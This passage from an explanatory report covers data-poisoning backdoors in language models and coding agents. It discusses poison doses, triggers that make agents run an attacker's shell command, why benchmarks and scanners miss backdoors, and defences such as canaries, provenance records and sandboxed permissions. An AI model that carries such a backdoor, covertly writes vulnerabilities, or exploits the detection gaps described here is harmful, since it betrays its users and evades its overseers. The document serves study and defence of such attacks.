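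The size of the dose is less clear. The paper gives the poisoned share as 0.000025% to 0.00005% of all tokens, but that would leave only a few dozen tokens per sample, too few for an English passage followed by a French or German continuation. If these figures are fractions mislabelled as percentages, the poisoned text totals about 100 million tokens, or some 2,000 per sample. That would match the absolute dose in the main experiments by Zhang's and Hu's groups, in 20 to 40 times as much training text. Either way, each backdoor had about 100 times as many poisoned samples as the 250 in Souly's study, so the result does not show that a few hundred would work at this scale.

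The argument is weaker for attacks that would do serious harm, because they need many more poisoned documents. In fine-tuning experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues, a backdoor that leaks a user's credentials never installed with fewer than 750 examples. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest agent trained by Hu and colleagues wrote the attacker's command for only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. If a dependable agent backdoor needs hundreds of thousands of documents, an attacker who writes one in every million documents of a corpus would fail even if the corpus were as large as Dolma.

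There is also no result at frontier scale. The largest model that these groups poisoned in pretraining and then put through both SFT and DPO had 7 billion parameters.

### Two readings of the evidence

Hu and colleagues are among the more alarmed researchers because they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their small models. When the trigger occurs in ordinary use, the attacker does not need access to the finished agent. The planted command downloads a program that the attacker can later replace, so one memorised command can cause different kinds of harm over time.

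A developer would also notice little sign of a backdoor, so they could follow every usual step correctly and still release a compromised agent.

Anthropic made the sceptical case a year earlier, when it announced the 250-document result. It called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poison first, and the developer can then inspect both the corpus and the trained model. It also argued that getting any chosen text into the corpus was harder for attackers than producing enough documents, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. The attacker then has to design a backdoor that withstands post-training and any targeted defences.

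The point about access is persuasive. Zhang and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of a corpus through Wikipedia alone, but the figure is near 0.009% when calculated from Dolma's published token counts. Comment sections could supply about 0.01%, so on these numbers each route provides only about a tenth of the 0.1% dose that produced the strong agent results. The point about longer pages is doubtful, because nobody has tested whether one long document can replace hundreds of separate ones. Souly's group suspects that a model needs several successive updates on poisoned text, and a single page might contribute to very few.

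Acting after the attacker helps a defender only if the defender knows what to look for. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* argues that the attacker has the advantage, because adding a few hundred documents takes far less work than defending against them. Both claims can be true, since a defender may have better information and still have more work to do.

The two readings mostly describe different attackers. The sceptical reading fits someone who can place a few hundred or a few thousand documents in the training data, while the alarmed reading fits someone who can place half a million. Measuring how well the ordinary trigger works at doses in between would decide between them, but nobody has done this.

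### What official bodies say

The main official reference is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts attacks by what the attacker wants to damage (a system's availability, its integrity or people's privacy), can access and knows. Under this scheme, the gibberish backdoor is an attack on availability, the shell-command backdoor is an attack on integrity, and the prompt-repetition backdoor is an attack on privacy.

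NIST's voluntary guidance lists poisoning as one of four classes of attack on generative AI, alongside evasion, privacy attacks and misuse. It was published in March 2025, seven months before the finding that poisoning takes a near-constant number of documents regardless of model size, so it could not take that finding into account.

The International AI Safety Report, which independent experts write for governments, warns that as few as 250 malicious documents can let attackers trigger undesired behaviour with particular prompts. That is accurate for making a base model produce gibberish, but a policymaker could easily take it to cover harmful behaviour in finished assistants, for which there is much less evidence.

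Anthropic has published the sceptical argument, and its staff and fellows have published the agent experiments. The company limits its claim about the document count to simple, low-stakes backdoors.

### What ordinary evaluation misses

Benchmarks may not reveal a backdoor, because they measure performance on typical inputs and a backdoor changes a model's behaviour only on rare ones. In the agent study, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter base models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean model. Hu and colleagues found that after all post-training, the poisoned agents chose the right first token of a shell command 67.2% of the time, against 64.6% for the clean agent. The poisoned agents matched the whole reference command slightly less often (11.5% against 11.9%).

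Running more tests helps very little if the trigger is rare. Suppose it appears in one prompt in 10 million and a developer runs a million test prompts. The chance of seeing the trigger is about 10%. If the backdoor fires on 1.8% of single responses, as it did in Hu's largest agents with the rare string, the chance of seeing the planted behaviour is about 0.2%. Even then, the scoring program might record the response as an ordinary mistake.

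Testers are more likely to find a backdoor if its trigger is an ordinary word, because they may use the word by accident. They would still have to notice that the prompts with wrong answers share that word, which they couldn't tell from an average benchmark score.

### Canary backdoors

Zhang and colleagues want developers to plant harmless backdoors, which they call canaries, in their own pretraining runs. They credit the idea in part to Google's 2023 report on its PaLM 2 model. These backdoors would show how well backdoors survive a company's real post-training, which outside researchers usually can't reproduce. Canaries would also give researchers models with known backdoors for testing detection methods.

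Godey and colleagues have carried out part of this plan, using poisoned samples from the UK AI Security Institute, and released the models for others to study. They used only one dose, so the models can't be used to determine how much poison is needed. The published activation rates cover only the base models. The group writes that the backdoors can persist "robustly throughout the training process", but this refers only to the rest of pretraining. The group also released SFT versions of some of the models, so anyone could now test whether the triggers still work after SFT.

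They also planted 130 invented facts but left analyzing them for later work. These facts may be the more useful canaries for agents, since the rule in the poison that worked best on Hu's agents was also written as a fact.

A developer who wanted to find the threshold would need to test several doses, with several triggers at each dose, because results near a threshold vary greatly between runs. A clean copy of a frontier model for comparison would require another pretraining run, but strings that never appeared in the corpus could serve as controls. The results would apply only to behaviours like the canary's. Even if a language switch survived post-training, a jailbreak might not, because safety training directly opposes jailbreaks.

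*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces how the French backdoor trigger works inside *Gaperon*'s 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads in the first 10% to 20% of the layers combine the trigger's tokens into a single signal, which passes through the middle of the network until the last layer turns it into French. Along the way, the signal does not resemble the model's normal representation of language, so a defence that searched the middle layers for signs of French would miss it.

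*LLM Forensics* (2026), also from Inria, separated the parts of a model that recognise a trigger from the parts that act on it. It studied language-switching backdoors in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but switching off such a feature did not always stop the behaviour. Removing other features did suppress it. A developer could therefore be able to detect a backdoor without being able to disable it. Both studies began with known triggers, which a developer looking for an attacker's backdoor would not have.

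### Scanning finished models for triggers

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for unknown triggers in a model's weights. It relies on three signs of a backdoor. A backdoored model pays attention to the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable when the trigger is present. It also tends to repeat parts of the data that poisoned it. Incomplete or corrupted versions of the trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact string. The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, scores suspicious strings against these signs and returns a ranked list of candidates.

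Microsoft tested the scanner on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it flagged 36 of 41 models whose backdoor gives a fixed response, and none of 13 clean ones. It also recovered a working trigger from most of six models trained to write insecure code, where the response varies. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time.

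Microsoft also says that its scanner needs access to the weights, works best on fixed responses, and may miss some kinds of trigger, such as those that owners plant to identify their own models.

A separate test found little memorised poison when the trigger was not a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor triggered by a way of talking about a subject. Of 512 samples drawn from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and even that sample would not have triggered it. The test covered only the sampling step, with far fewer safeguards against a miss than a full scanner has, but the scanner depends on that step.

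Developers can also look for a trigger without running the model. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses only the weights to rank every token in the vocabulary by suspicion. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The method failed in all 16 cases where the attacker had adapted to it, and adapting did not make the backdoors less effective.

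Developers can't assume that either scanner would catch a backdoor from pretraining, because researchers tested both on backdoors they had installed after pretraining. A model may repeat poisoned text less readily if it saw 250 poisoned documents among trillions of clean tokens than if it has just trained on concentrated poison. Backdoors learned in pretraining may also require a closer match to the trigger. In the language-switching tests by Souly and colleagues, several backdoored models kept writing in English when the prompt contained a string that resembled the trigger. The Gaperon models would be good for testing both possibilities.

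Detecting that a backdoor is firing may be easier than finding its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments on models like those in *Sleeper Agents*, in which simple classifiers detected from a model's internal activity when it was about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on AUROC, a measure on which 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Some were trained on general examples that did not include the trigger. The survey also cites a form of adversarial training that removed more of a backdoor than standard methods did, without knowledge of the trigger.

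### Provenance records and checks on an agent's actions

Hu and colleagues want developers to treat the origin of pretraining text as part of an agent's security. In practice, this means preferring trusted sources, giving anonymous web text less weight and recording where each document came from. These records are mainly useful after someone discovers a trigger, since they don't show which documents are poisoned. A developer could then find the documents that contain the trigger, see what else came from the same source and work out which models trained on those documents.

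Developers can't guarantee a clean corpus, so Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check what an agent does. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to run a command to cause harm. The researchers suggest running agents in an isolated environment with as few permissions as possible, allowing only approved operations or asking a person to confirm risky ones, and using classifiers to examine commands before they run. These measures help against all four kinds of attacker, including an insider and a publisher of altered weights, even if nobody knows a backdoor exists.

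An imperfect check can still leave considerable risk when an agent meets the trigger often. If an agent writes the attacker's command in half its responses and a check stops 99% of them, the command gets through in 0.5% of responses. Over 32 responses, the chance that it gets through at least once is about 15% if the check's errors are independent. The errors probably would not be independent for the fixed command in Hu's experiments, because a check would probably either catch that command every time or keep missing it.

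Limits on permissions do not depend on recognising a malicious command, so they also protect against attacks that no classifier has seen. Neither permission limits nor classifiers would do much about a coding agent that writes subtle vulnerabilities, because the agent would be doing what the user allowed it to do. The developer would have to find them by reviewing the code.
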